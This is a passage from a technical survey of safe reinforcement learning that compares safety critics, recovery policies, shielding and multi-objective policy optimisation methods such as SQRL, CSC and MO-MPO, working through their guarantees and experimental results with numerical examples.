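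Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. Its average final cost was within the limit on all nine. On the goal task with the simple robot, CSPO earned a reward of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, while the plain multiplier earned 21.8 at a cost of 22.0. On HalfCheetah, CSPO earned 2,008, well below the 2,798 that PID earned at a cost of 24.2. PID earned only 6.4 on the goal task, where Spoor and colleagues' PID agent had earned 24.7 at a higher cost. Published comparisons with PID therefore depend heavily on PID's gains and the length of training.

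CSPO also recovers faster from violations. On the goal task, it took an average of 3.1 epochs of 20,000 steps to return within the limit, compared with 7.1 for the plain multiplier and 6.5 for PID. It had 66 violations per run, compared with 112 for the plain multiplier and 144 for PID. But on the button task with the same robot, it had more violations than the plain multiplier, 104 compared with 83, although each was shorter. The correction starts only once the estimated cost is above the limit, and it needs an accurate estimate of the cost gradient, which Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge is hard to obtain when costs are rare.

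## What does a safety critic learn, and how far can its estimate be trusted?

Unlike a penalty, a safety critic can filter out a risky action before the agent takes it. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), a method built around such a filter. The filter is only as reliable as the critic's estimate of risk, and an agent usually has the least experience of the most dangerous actions.

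### Learning from a failure signal

SQRL needs only a failure signal $I(s)$, which is 1 if the robot has fallen or dropped what it was holding and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode. The critic estimates the discounted probability that a failure will follow an action:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma_s\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $\gamma_s$ is a discount factor for safety, separate from the one for reward. The value is 1 in a failure state, $\gamma_s$ for an action that leads directly to one, and $\gamma_s^2$ for an action that makes failure certain one step after that. Repeated updates pass these values back to earlier states and actions, as they do with reward.

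Training has two phases. In pre-training, the agent learns an easier task where failures are tolerable, for example in simulation or on a slow-moving robot with a person nearby. In fine-tuning, it learns a harder task where failures matter, and the critic masks the policy's risky actions:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\le\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

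The threshold $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable risk, 0.1 by default. The program draws several candidate actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold, and chooses among the rest, favouring those the policy rates as likely. If none passes, it takes the candidate with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, this action typically steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much more reward in that episode. During pre-training, the program favours actions just below the threshold because they show most clearly where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies.

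With a filter alone, the policy could keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. Fine-tuning therefore adds the term $\lambda\,(\varepsilon-Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a))$ to the actor's objective and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ during training. The actor gradually learns to propose actions that pass the filter, which still removes any that don't.

### Whose risk does the critic estimate?

The risk of an action depends on what the agent does next. Suppose a robot can walk up to the edge of a shelf, where it can still turn back. If the unfiltered policy steps off the edge half the time and $\gamma_s=0.7$, walking to the edge has an estimated risk of $0.7\times0.5\times0.7=0.245$, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 blocks it. But the filter would also block stepping off, which scores 0.7, so walking to the edge carries no risk under the filtered policy.

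A replay buffer makes this pessimism worse because it holds actions from every earlier policy, including the nearly random one from the start of training. A safe action can then look dangerous because unsafe ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore define the critic's estimate in terms of the filtered policy and train the critic on recent episodes collected with the filter on.

Their implementation departs from this definition by drawing the next action $a'$ in the Bellman target from the unfiltered policy. This change was meant to avoid a problem early in training, when the critic predicted that most actions would fail and wrongly rejected most of the safe ones. If training converged exactly, the critic would then estimate the unfiltered policy's risk, and the edge of the shelf would score 0.245 again until the policy itself had learned to turn back.

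### Three simulated tasks

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three tasks. They compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), which had the same pre-training but no safety critic, and with several safe methods, including one whose critic models the whole distribution of returns.

In the first task, an agent with noisy movements could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. With SQRL, it fell 1% of the time during fine-tuning. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to run at 0.4 metres per second after pre-training at 0.3. It fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with SAC. In the third, a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than it had in pre-training. The hand dropped the cube least often with SQRL but turned it better with SAC.

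In the lava task, the threshold also controlled how much risk the agent took. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ the agent walked around the pits, and with $\varepsilon=0.2$ it went straight between them.

These fall rates leave out the failures in pre-training, which lasted 50,000 steps for the lava task, 500,000 for Minitaur and a million for the cube. SQRL moves many of the failures to a pre-training environment where they do less harm, which is useful if such an environment exists and resembles the real task closely enough.

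### What discounting does to the estimate

A failure that is certain to happen in $k$ steps scores $\gamma_s^k$, not 1. A threshold can therefore allow an action that makes failure certain, if the failure is far enough away. The last column of the table assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing on every step, the highest that a threshold of 0.1 allows.

| Discount | Score if failure is certain in 10 steps | Score if failure is certain in 100 steps | Shortest delay that passes a threshold of 0.1 | Chance of failing within 500 steps |
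|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.028 | Below $10^{-15}$ | 7 steps | Over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 22 steps | 99.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 230 steps | 43% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 2,302 steps | 5.4% |

SQRL used a discount of 0.7 for Minitaur and the cube and 0.65 for the lava task. With 0.7, its filter passes any action that leads to failure only after seven or more steps. It would also pass an agent with a 4.7% chance of falling on every step, although that agent would almost certainly fall within 100 steps. The critic's output is therefore closer to a warning about the next few steps than to the probability of a fall in a 500-step episode. Such a warning is enough when the agent can still recover in the last six steps before a failure, as a robot that has begun to wobble often can, but it comes too late for a car that needs 25 steps to stop.

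Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, every policy during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure at or below $\varepsilon$. As the table shows, this guarantee is weak when the discount factor is low. They also assume that any action that can cause an immediate failure does so with probability above $\varepsilon$, and conclude that the filter removes every such action. But the critic discounts immediate failures too, so some of these actions can pass. With $\gamma_s=0.7$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, an action with a 14% chance of immediate failure and no later risk scores 0.098, which is below the threshold.

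A discount close to 1 would fix most of this, but it makes the critic harder to train. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why for a related critic, which estimates the worst future value of a safety signal. That critic's Bellman update is guaranteed to converge only if the discount is below 1, but its estimate becomes exact only as the discount approaches 1. Each update also carries information about a failure back just one step, so it takes many updates to reach a decision that caused the failure much earlier.

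They look ahead a randomly chosen number of real steps, $n$, and take the worst signal along the way. The critic's estimate of what comes after enters the target only with probability $\delta^n$. A parameter $\lambda$, unrelated to the multiplier, makes the average look-ahead $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps long, so $\lambda=0.99$ gives 100 steps. The estimate converges whenever $\delta<1$, and it becomes more accurate as $\lambda$ approaches 1. If the signal is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, and both parameters are 0.99, a failure certain in 100 steps scores about 0.73, compared with 0.37 under one-step updates. On simulated and real humanoid robots, the method located the boundary of the safe states more accurately than one-step updates did. However, it evaluates a fixed policy, which is easier than evaluating one that is still learning.

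Discounting lowers the probability a safety critic estimates, so the critic is too optimistic if it estimates the probability of failure and too pessimistic if it estimates the probability of success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares discounted estimates of success with the true probability of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states, and finds that a compensation factor makes the estimates much less conservative.

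### Overestimating risk on purpose

SQRL tries to keep its critic from being too pessimistic. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, instead train a critic to overestimate risk, so that its mistakes are more likely to be harmless. Their method, CSC, has no separate pre-training phase. The critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q_C-y_C)^2\big]$$

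where $\mathcal D$ is the replay buffer and $y_C$ is the usual Bellman target. The final term fits the critic to its targets. The part in large brackets raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the buffer.

For a small problem with a table in place of a network, one can solve for the minimum exactly. If $\pi_{\mathcal D}(a\mid s)$ is the share of action $a$ among the stored actions in state $s$, the update gives

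$$Q_C(s,a)=y_C(s,a)+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathcal D}(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use $\alpha=0.5$. Suppose an action makes up 20% of the stored actions. The action's estimated risk rises by 0.1 if the policy now chooses it 24% of the time, and falls by 0.1 if the policy chooses it 16% of the time. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's own choices, but it can underestimate the risk of an action that the policy now chooses less often than it used to.

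Before each step, the program draws an action from the policy and checks whether its estimated risk is below a threshold. It tries up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold changes from epoch to epoch:

$$\varepsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-\hat V_C)$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure and $\hat V_C$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous epoch. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\chi=0.03$, as in the experiments, the threshold is 0.0003 after an epoch without failures, and it is zero or negative after an epoch with a failure rate of 3% or more. It starts at zero, because the program initialises $\hat V_C$ to $\chi$. A neural network can seldom distinguish a risk of 0.0003 from one of 0.003, so the filter in effect often just picks the action that looks safest out of 100.

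The actor's update also uses the critic's estimate, weighted by an adjustable multiplier. A further constraint limits how far each update may move the policy, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

### Does the bound on failures fall below 1?

Theorem 1 of Bharadhwaj and colleagues states that, with high probability, the new policy after each update satisfies

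$$V_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\le\;\chi+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

- $V_C(\pi_{\text{new}})$ is the new policy's expected probability of failure. The proof uses an inequality for discounted costs, so strictly this is a discounted probability.
- $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure.
- $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks as the agent collects more data.
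- $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage, meaning how much riskier an action is than the old policy's average choice in the same state.
- The last term covers the change in the policy. $\delta$ is the largest KL step, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is $1{,}400\,A_{\max}$. Nobody can compute $A_{\max}$ before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the only general limit they have, 2. The term is then 2,800, which is too large to be useful in an upper bound on a probability, since a probability can't exceed 1.

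For the overestimate $\Delta$ to cancel the last term and bring the bound down to $\chi$, it would have to exceed 28. But if all estimates lie between 0 and 1, an advantage cannot be wrong by more than 2, which subtracts at most 200 from the bound. Smaller policy steps would help in principle, but the KL step would have to be about eight million times smaller to bring the last term below 1. The term is also below 1 if $A_{\max}$ is under 0.0007, which means that the new policy's actions are on average no more than 0.07 percentage points riskier in any state. The algorithm does not ensure this next to a trap. With the settings in the experiments, the theorem shows which quantities matter but does not limit the number of failures.

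The guarantee also requires every action to pass the filter, and the program breaks this condition whenever it stops searching after 100 failed tries. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint does not hold early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. They note that making the critic more pessimistic would not help, because no action would pass and the agent would stop.

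CSC's experimental results are stronger than its theorem. In two of the five simulated tasks, a simple agent or a car crosses a maze with traps. In two more, a robot arm pushes a block without toppling it or without letting it leave a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot starts with a controller that can already stand and learns to walk without falling. CSC reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe methods, with similar or better task reward. The comparison included CPO, an ensemble of 20 safety critics and an agent with a constant penalty of 10 for failure. CPO and the ensemble also came close to zero failures, but later than CSC. Each result averages only four training runs. With $\chi=0$, CSC still failed quite often at first, and its average failure rate fell below the specified limits after about 500 episodes.

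### Handing over to a recovery policy

A filter can choose only among the actions the policy proposes. If a policy trained for speed proposes 100 ways of driving fast, all of them may be unsafe. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains a second policy, called the recovery policy, for these situations. The task policy maximises reward alone, and the recovery policy takes over when a violation is likely and guides the agent back to safety. Before the task begins, the agent uses existing data to learn where violations happen.

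*Recovery RL* tests its method in six simulated domains and on a physical robot that avoids obstacles using camera images. It compares the method with five that optimise reward and safety together, using the ratio of task successes to violations. By this measure, the method was 2 to 20 times more efficient than the next best in simulation and 3 times more efficient on the robot. More successes also raise this ratio, so violations may not have fallen by the same factor.

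The decision to hand over control still depends on an estimate of risk, and the recovery policy has to work once it takes over. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a method for robot manipulation, assumes that the recovery policy chooses a safe action with high probability in any state. It counts an action as safe if the expected violations over the next $H$ steps stay below a threshold. In an irrecoverable state close to failure, no action is safe by this definition, so the assumption can hold only if the handover happens early enough.

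### Judging a whole manoeuvre

Another way to avoid late warnings is to judge several steps at once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) does this with options, which are ready-made behaviours that run for several steps, such as "drive to the next junction on the left". Hand-written logical rules give the probability that each step is safe. The critic learns the probability that the whole option is safe, which is the expected product of the step probabilities. If each step of a 20-step drive is 98% safe, the whole drive is only 67% safe.

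The critic's recursion uses the option's chance of ending at each step in place of a discount factor, and updates converge as long as every option ends within some fixed number of steps. Unlike the critic in SQRL, this one counts a danger near the end of an option in full, and its estimate doesn't depend on how the agent chooses between options. The estimate therefore stays valid while that choice is still changing.

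The program keeps risky options but multiplies each option's probability by its estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose an option that is 90% safe and one that is 10% safe. After reweighting, it picks the safer one 90% of the time, and its risk falls from 50% to 18%. A filter that discarded the riskier option would reduce the risk to 10%.

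Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid city, with ten training runs per method. On a large map, the agent had to take a long detour around a military zone and, during school hours, around pedestrians. A critic trained alongside the policy reduced total violations by 87% relative to the same agent without a shield and by 83% relative to an agent with an adjustable multiplier. These were the only two comparison methods that reliably reached the goal. A critic trained beforehand had almost no violations. On a smaller map, where the agent had to repeat its previous action 30% of the time, as if it had inertia, the method had 75% fewer violations than a shield that looks one step ahead, and 98% fewer with a critic trained beforehand.

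The percentages come from a favourable setting in which the designers supplied the options and correct rules, and the sensors had no noise. The critic also evaluates each option only until it ends, so it can rate a drive to a junction as safe even when every option from there is dangerous.

### Capping reward with safety

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, build the safety estimate into the value that the actor maximises. They use a safety margin $g(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A safety critic $Q_g$ estimates the smallest margin that the agent will reach under its current policy. Leaving out the adversary that disturbs the agent in their full version, the joint value is

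$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r,\,g\}+\gamma\,\min\Big\{r+\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],\;Q_g(s,a)\Big\}$$

If an action leads to a violation, $Q_g$ is negative, and the second minimum caps the action's value so that no amount of reward can make it high. The agent therefore doesn't need a multiplier or a separate filter.

The cap should not affect safe actions, so the safety critic's values for those actions must be higher than any return the agent could earn. Rao and colleagues ensure this by multiplying the margin by a constant $K$. With rewards up to 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and a safety value of at least 0.1 for every safe policy, their formula requires $K\ge1{,}010$. The designer therefore still has to choose a large enough constant, as with a fixed penalty. If safe policies can come arbitrarily close to the boundary, no finite $K$ is certain to give the best safe policy. In practice, the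 designer raises $K$ as far as numerical stability permits.

For small problems where values are stored in a table, the agent provably converges, under further assumptions, to the best policy that never leaves the safe set. The neural version, JointSAC, has no such guarantee. Over 11 simulated tasks with an adversary pushing the robot, its highest average cost was 0.03 per episode, on the one-legged Hopper. Its reward there was 3,267, compared with 1,170 for a safety filter that had no violations and 1,074 for PPO with a multiplier, whose average cost was 0.97. On the two-legged Walker2d, PPO with a multiplier got a higher reward than JointSAC (3,963 against 2,870), but its cost was 0.25, while JointSAC's was 0.

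Each figure comes from 1,500 test episodes. Even if all were independent and free of violations, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 500. The method also requires a measure of how close each state is to a violation, whereas SQRL and CSC require only a signal that a failure has happened. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that this margin is often hard to specify outside a simulator.

### Few failures to learn from

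A safety critic learns from failures, which become rare as the agent improves. If the agent takes similar actions 1,000 times without failing, this shows only that their risk is probably below 0.3%. Showing that the risk is below 0.03%, as CSC requires, would take about 10,000 failure-free trials of each kind of action.

*Meta SAC-Lag* (Honari, Soufi Enayati et al., 2024) keeps a second buffer that holds only failures, so that the critic sees them more often. This speeds up learning but can distort the critic's estimate. If an action fails once in 100 trials and the failure appears in both buffers, the critic learns from two failures in 101 examples and estimates the risk at about 2% instead of 1%. A fixed threshold then no longer corresponds to the level of risk the designer intended. *Meta SAC-Lag* adjusts the threshold during training, because Lagrangian methods perform poorly when the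 designer sets it imprecisely.

### Unfamiliar actions

A neural network critic estimates the risk of any action, including ones unlike anything in its training data. Some of these estimates are too low by chance, and a program that searches for low estimates will find them. Suppose 100 candidate actions all have a true risk of 0.2, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each action then has about a 2% chance of an estimate below a threshold of 0.1, but the chance that at least one estimate falls below it is about 90%. In practice, errors for similar actions tend to be similar, which weakens the effect. Still, the more actions the agent considers, the more likely it is to take one because the critic underestimates its risk.

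*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in agents that learn only from stored data. If the critic's target uses the lowest hazard over all possible actions, the target relies on actions outside the data and the critic underestimates the danger. Their method restricts the search to actions like those in the data, trains two critics and uses the higher of their estimates.

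A safety critic can also be too pessimistic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a critic that judged only states, predicted with a standard dynamics model, became wrongly pessimistic when the environment changed, so the safety layer corrected actions that needed no correction. A critic that took both the state and the action as input was more robust. *EigenSafe* (2025) reports that its method, which also learns from failure labels, may have difficulty distinguishing truly safe regions from regions where it has little data.

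### A policy that moves faster than its critic

A critic's estimates apply to the policy that produced its training data. As the actor improves, it visits new states and acts differently in old ones, so the estimates lag behind the current policy. *EigenSafe* warns that its estimates can overstate the safety of some areas until the policy has settled.

The methods above handle this differently. CSC limits the size of each policy update. Rao and colleagues make the safety critic learn faster than the joint value that determines the policy. SQRL trains its critic on recent episodes during pre-training, but its fine-tuning algorithm leaves the critic unchanged while the policy adapts to a new task. In one test, the ground also had 25% more friction than in pre-training. The proof for SQRL assumes that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent meets later, which is doubtful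 when the new task requires a faster gait or a larger turn of the cube.

### When no safe action remains

Even a perfect critic can't prevent failure once the agent is in an irrecoverable state. The filter can only pick the action with the lowest score, and with a discounted critic that is often the one that delays the failure longest. Delay may reduce the harm, since a car that brakes too late still hits at a lower speed than one that doesn't brake. But the critic's score doesn't reflect how severe a failure is, because its signal is 1 for gentle and violent failures alike.

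The proof for SQRL excludes this case by assuming that every non-failure state has an action that may lead to another non-failure state. This rules out irrecoverable states in a deterministic environment, but it is too weak in a random one. An action with a one in a thousand chance of avoiding failure satisfies the assumption, while the filter needs an action with a risk of at most 10%. To keep the agent out of states where no action passes the filter, the critic has to give a high score to the last action where a different choice would have avoided them. This requires a discount factor that keeps that score high despite the delay before failure, and training data in which the agent made that mistake.

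## What happens when safety is one objective among several in policy optimisation?

A program can also use a safety critic without any threshold. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent has several reward functions, one of which may measure safety, and each policy update trades them off. This gives safety some influence on the policy, but the trade-off determines how much harm the trained agent does.

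### Objectives and constraints

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the set of all Pareto-optimal policies is the Pareto front.

The robot can cross a patch quickly for a return of 7.29 and a cost of 1.71, or go round it for a return of 5.31 and no cost. Crossing slowly and reaching the goal at $t=5$ would give a return of 5.90 and a cost of 3.10, so the fast crossing dominates the slow one. But neither the fast crossing nor the detour dominates the other. If there are no better routes, both are Pareto-optimal, and so is every random mixture of the two, so Pareto optimality does not rule out a policy that drives over the patch in every episode.

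A cost limit of 0.5 excludes every mixture that crosses more than 29% of the time. No amount of reward makes a policy acceptable while its cost is above the limit, and once the cost is below the limit, reducing it further brings no benefit. When safety is an objective instead, less harm is always better, but enough reward can always compensate for more harm. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference as one between a binary outcome and a continuous path of improvement.

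A task can have both multiple rewards and safety constraints. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a policy safe Pareto-optimal if it satisfies every constraint and is not dominated by any other policy that satisfies them all. With a single reward, a safe Pareto-optimal policy is a solution of the CMDP.

### How MO-MPO updates a policy

The usual way to combine objectives is a weighted sum, but the effect of each weight depends on the objectives' units, as it does with a penalty weight. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose designer would have to weigh square feet of floor against kilowatt-hours and newtons. In the paper's method, the designer instead chooses how far each objective may change the policy in one update.

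MO-MPO (multi-objective maximum a posteriori policy optimisation) extends MPO, an actor-critic that samples several actions in each state, gives more weight to those with higher estimated values, and trains the policy to imitate the weighted sample. Each MO-MPO update has three steps.

1. Evaluate the current policy. A separate critic $Q_k$ for each objective $k$ estimates the value of following the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. If each critic assumed that the agent would next take the best action for that critic's own objective, it would overestimate, because the real policy has to compromise.
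2. Improve each objective separately. The program computes an action distribution that favours actions with high values for that objective:

$$q_k(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q_k(s,a)/\eta_k\big)$$

The temperature $\eta_k$ sets how strongly. The designer chooses $\epsilon_k$, the largest permitted KL divergence between $q_k$ and the current policy, averaged over states. The program then finds the temperature that minimises

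$$\eta\,\epsilon_k+\eta\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\exp\!\big(Q_k(s,a)/\eta\big)\Big]$$

3. Fit one policy to all the distributions. The program adjusts the policy to maximise $\sum_k\mathbb{E}_s\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q_k}[\log\pi(a\mid s)]$, with a further limit on the total change.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues usually choose $\epsilon_k$ between 0.001 and 0.1. An objective with $\epsilon_k=0$ has no influence. If a penalty's $\epsilon_k$ is too large, the agent may learn to do nothing, since that is often the easiest way to avoid the penalty.

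### A choice between fast and slow

Suppose a robot has two actions, and its current policy chooses each half the time. The reward temperature is 0.5 and the safety temperature is 0.1.

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Reward value | 1 | 0.5 |
| Safety value | −0.3 | 0 |
| Probability in the reward distribution | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Probability in the safety distribution | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Probability in the fitted policy | 0.39 | 0.61 |

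The reward distribution gives "fast" a probability of $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1})=0.73$, and the safety distribution gives it $e^{-3}/(e^{-3}+1)=0.05$. If the policy can represent any probabilities and the limit on total change does not bind, the best fit is the average of the two, 0.39.

These temperatures correspond to an $\epsilon$ of 0.11 for reward and 0.50 for safety. If the program repeats the update with the same two limits, the probability of "fast" falls to about 0.21 and stays there. At that point the safety distribution puts all its probability on "slow" and the reward distribution gives "fast" a probability of 0.42, so their average is again 0.21.

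The robot therefore drives fast about a fifth of the time, with an average safety value of −0.06. If the designer would accept nothing worse than −0.03, this policy would be twice as harmful as permitted. Safety influences the choice of policy, but the update does not check it against any such limit.

### Why the scale of the reward drops out

If every value of one objective becomes 20 times larger, the temperature that minimises the expression also becomes 20 times larger, so the ratio $Q_k/\eta_k$ and the action distribution don't change.

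Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested how reward scale affects MO-MPO and a weighted sum of the objectives, using a task with one decision, three actions and two objectives. When the rewards were similar in size, the two methods learned similar policies. When the rewards for one objective were 20 times larger, the weighted sum favoured that objective even when its weight was 0.1 and the other's was 0.9. MO-MPO learned the same policies as before.

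This property is useful when units are arbitrary, but it also discards information about how serious a harm is. In the example above, if both objectives have the same $\epsilon$, the robot drives fast half the time whether the safety value of "fast" is −0.3 or −300. Making every harm a thousand times worse would not change the policy. Relative severity still matters between states, because one temperature applies to all of them, so the safety objective changes the policy most in states where the actions differ most in safety.

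### What the experiments found

A common test of multi-objective methods is Deep Sea Treasure, a grid in which more valuable treasures lie further away and the agent loses 1 point per step. MO-MPO found all ten policies on the Pareto front, while a weighted sum found eight. The comparison is uneven, because MO-MPO was run with 303 settings and the weighted sum with 101. Abdolmaleki and colleagues expect that the weighted sum would have found all ten with better-chosen weights.

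On harder tasks, the methods were compared by hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the Pareto front a method finds and a fixed, poor reference point. A larger area means a better set of trade-offs.

| Task | Weighted sum | MO-MPO |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid runs with little effort | 6.4 million | 7.1 million |
| The same, with the effort penalty 10 times larger | 26 million | 69 million |
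| Robot hand presses a block gently | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Robot hand turns a dial gently | 14.4 | 15.4 |

The two humanoid rows use different reference points, so values can be compared only within each row. With the larger penalty, the weighted sum no longer produced fast-running policies, while MO-MPO did. Both methods in the table estimate each objective separately. A third version, which trained a single critic on the weighted sum of rewards, had a hypervolume of only 2.2 million with the larger penalty.

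In a task where a humanoid imitates recorded human movements, the weighted sum had the larger hypervolume. Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that its advantage came from policies that gave one objective far too much or too little importance.

They also trained a real Sawyer robot arm to insert a peg into a hole while keeping the forces on its wrist low. MO-MPO matched the better of two weighted sums on each objective, though with only one training run per setting. The arm learned to use less force through a penalty, but a separate check protected the hardware by ending an episode whenever the force exceeded a threshold.

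MO-MPO produces one policy per run, so mapping a whole Pareto front takes many runs. Liu et al., in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train an initial set of policies and then fill gaps in the front with constrained optimisation, maximising one objective while requiring the others to exceed a threshold.

### Adding a limit to MPO

Abdolmaleki and colleagues prefer objectives to limits partly because limits can be hard to set, since a designer seldom knows in advance how much effort a robot's motors will need. A year earlier, several of the same researchers had argued in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) that limits are often easier to choose than weights, because a minimum speed or maximum energy use is more intuitive than a coefficient. Both arguments hold for their own examples. A designer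 can often state an acceptable collision rate before training, but few could state an acceptable average motor force.

Bohez and colleagues add a multiplier to MPO. In their main tasks the task reward has the limit, and the agent minimises cost while keeping the reward above a minimum, but the same mathematics applies to a limit on cost. The actor maximises

$$\frac{\lambda(s)\,\big(Q_r(s,a)-\bar V_r\big)-Q_c(s,a)}{\lambda(s)+1}$$

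where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the reward and cost critics and $\bar V_r$ is the minimum value. Dividing by $\lambda(s)+1$ makes the two weights add up to 1, so a large multiplier does not produce huge values that destabilise the actor. The multiplier depends on the state, and the same network outputs it along with both critics.

The limit applies only on average when all states share one multiplier. Giving each state its own multiplier is stricter, because the expected future reward must then be high enough from every state the agent visits. The constraint is on discounted future reward, though, so the agent can still satisfy it despite a brief drop in reward.

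They tested the method on a simulated Minitaur robot that had to maintain a minimum speed on rough ground while using as little power as possible. With a single multiplier, the robot alternated between running too slowly and too fast for much of training. State-dependent multipliers kept it closer to the target of 0.5 metres per second, and it ended 0.05 metres per second above the target while using 143 watts. With the best fixed penalty weight, it ended 0.13 metres per second above the target and used 251 watts. With the largest weight, it stood still.

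The limit held less well in other conditions. A version trained for a range of speeds up to 0.5 fell 0.04 short of a target of 0.6, and its power use doubled. A simulated humanoid had to earn an average reward of at least 0.9 per step while walking. It averaged 0.903 over the second half of each episode but 0.869 over the whole episode, because it first had to get its balance.

On a real Sawyer arm, the agent had to keep a cube visible to a camera 95% of the time while moving it to a target. It learned to meet the visibility requirement in about 200 training steps and only then improved at reaching. Under this design, then, the agent starts by violating the limit and has to learn to meet it. Bohez and colleagues rely on the assumptions of RCPO, the earlier method with an adjustable multiplier, for convergence, and they give no bound on violations during training.

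*A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) presents LP3 (learning preferences and policies in parallel), which generalises the ordinary multiplier method. LP3 treats the reward and each cost as separate objectives and learns which preference among them meets the constraints. One variant learns a set of policies that satisfy constraints, for designers who do not yet know the exact limit.

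In the example of the fast and slow actions, a program could learn a preference that brings the probability of "fast" down to 10%. Raising the safety objective's $\epsilon$ would not help, because that objective already puts all its probability on "slow". The program would have to lower the reward objective's $\epsilon$ from 0.11 to about 0.044.

### Switching to cost reduction

*Safe and Balanced* presents CR-MOPO (constraint-rectified multi-objective policy optimisation), a method without multipliers. Before each update, the algorithm estimates every cost and compares it with its limit plus a small tolerance.

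- If all costs pass, the program updates the policy to improve the objectives.
- If any cost fails, the program picks one that does and updates the policy only to reduce that cost, whatever happens to the objectives.

In the two-state example from earlier sections, where the best policy stays on the left with probability 2/3, this rule lets the agent move more often until its cost passes the limit, then makes it move less often. Its probability of staying on the left therefore oscillates around 2/3.

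With several objectives, an update that helps one may harm another, a problem called gradient conflict. CR-MOPO searches for an update direction that maximises the smallest gain among the objectives while staying close to the weighted average of their gradients.

Gu and colleagues prove that for small problems with values stored in a table, the expected cost of the final policy exceeds each limit by no more than the tolerance. The program chooses that policy at random from those that passed the check, so the bound is an average over them. The tolerance shrinks slowly. With 100 states, four actions, two objectives and $\gamma=0.9$, and with the unspecified constants in the formula set to 1, reaching a tolerance of 1 takes 16 million updates, when the highest possible cost is 10. With $\gamma=0.99$, reaching the same tolerance takes 160 billion updates, though the highest possible cost is then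 100. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and it doesn't bound the cost of every policy produced during training.

The experiments do not test safety from the start of training either. In most tasks the program began to reduce violations only after 40 epochs. Costs then fell to their limits while rewards kept rising. On a walking task with a cost limit of 1.5, CR-MOPO earned more than 600 for moving and more than 800 for keeping its height, compared with about 250 and 800 for LP3. But Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) gave CR-MOPO's two figures the other way round in an earlier version of *Safe and Balanced*. If the earlier labels are right, LP3 may have had the better height reward, and neither method dominates the other.

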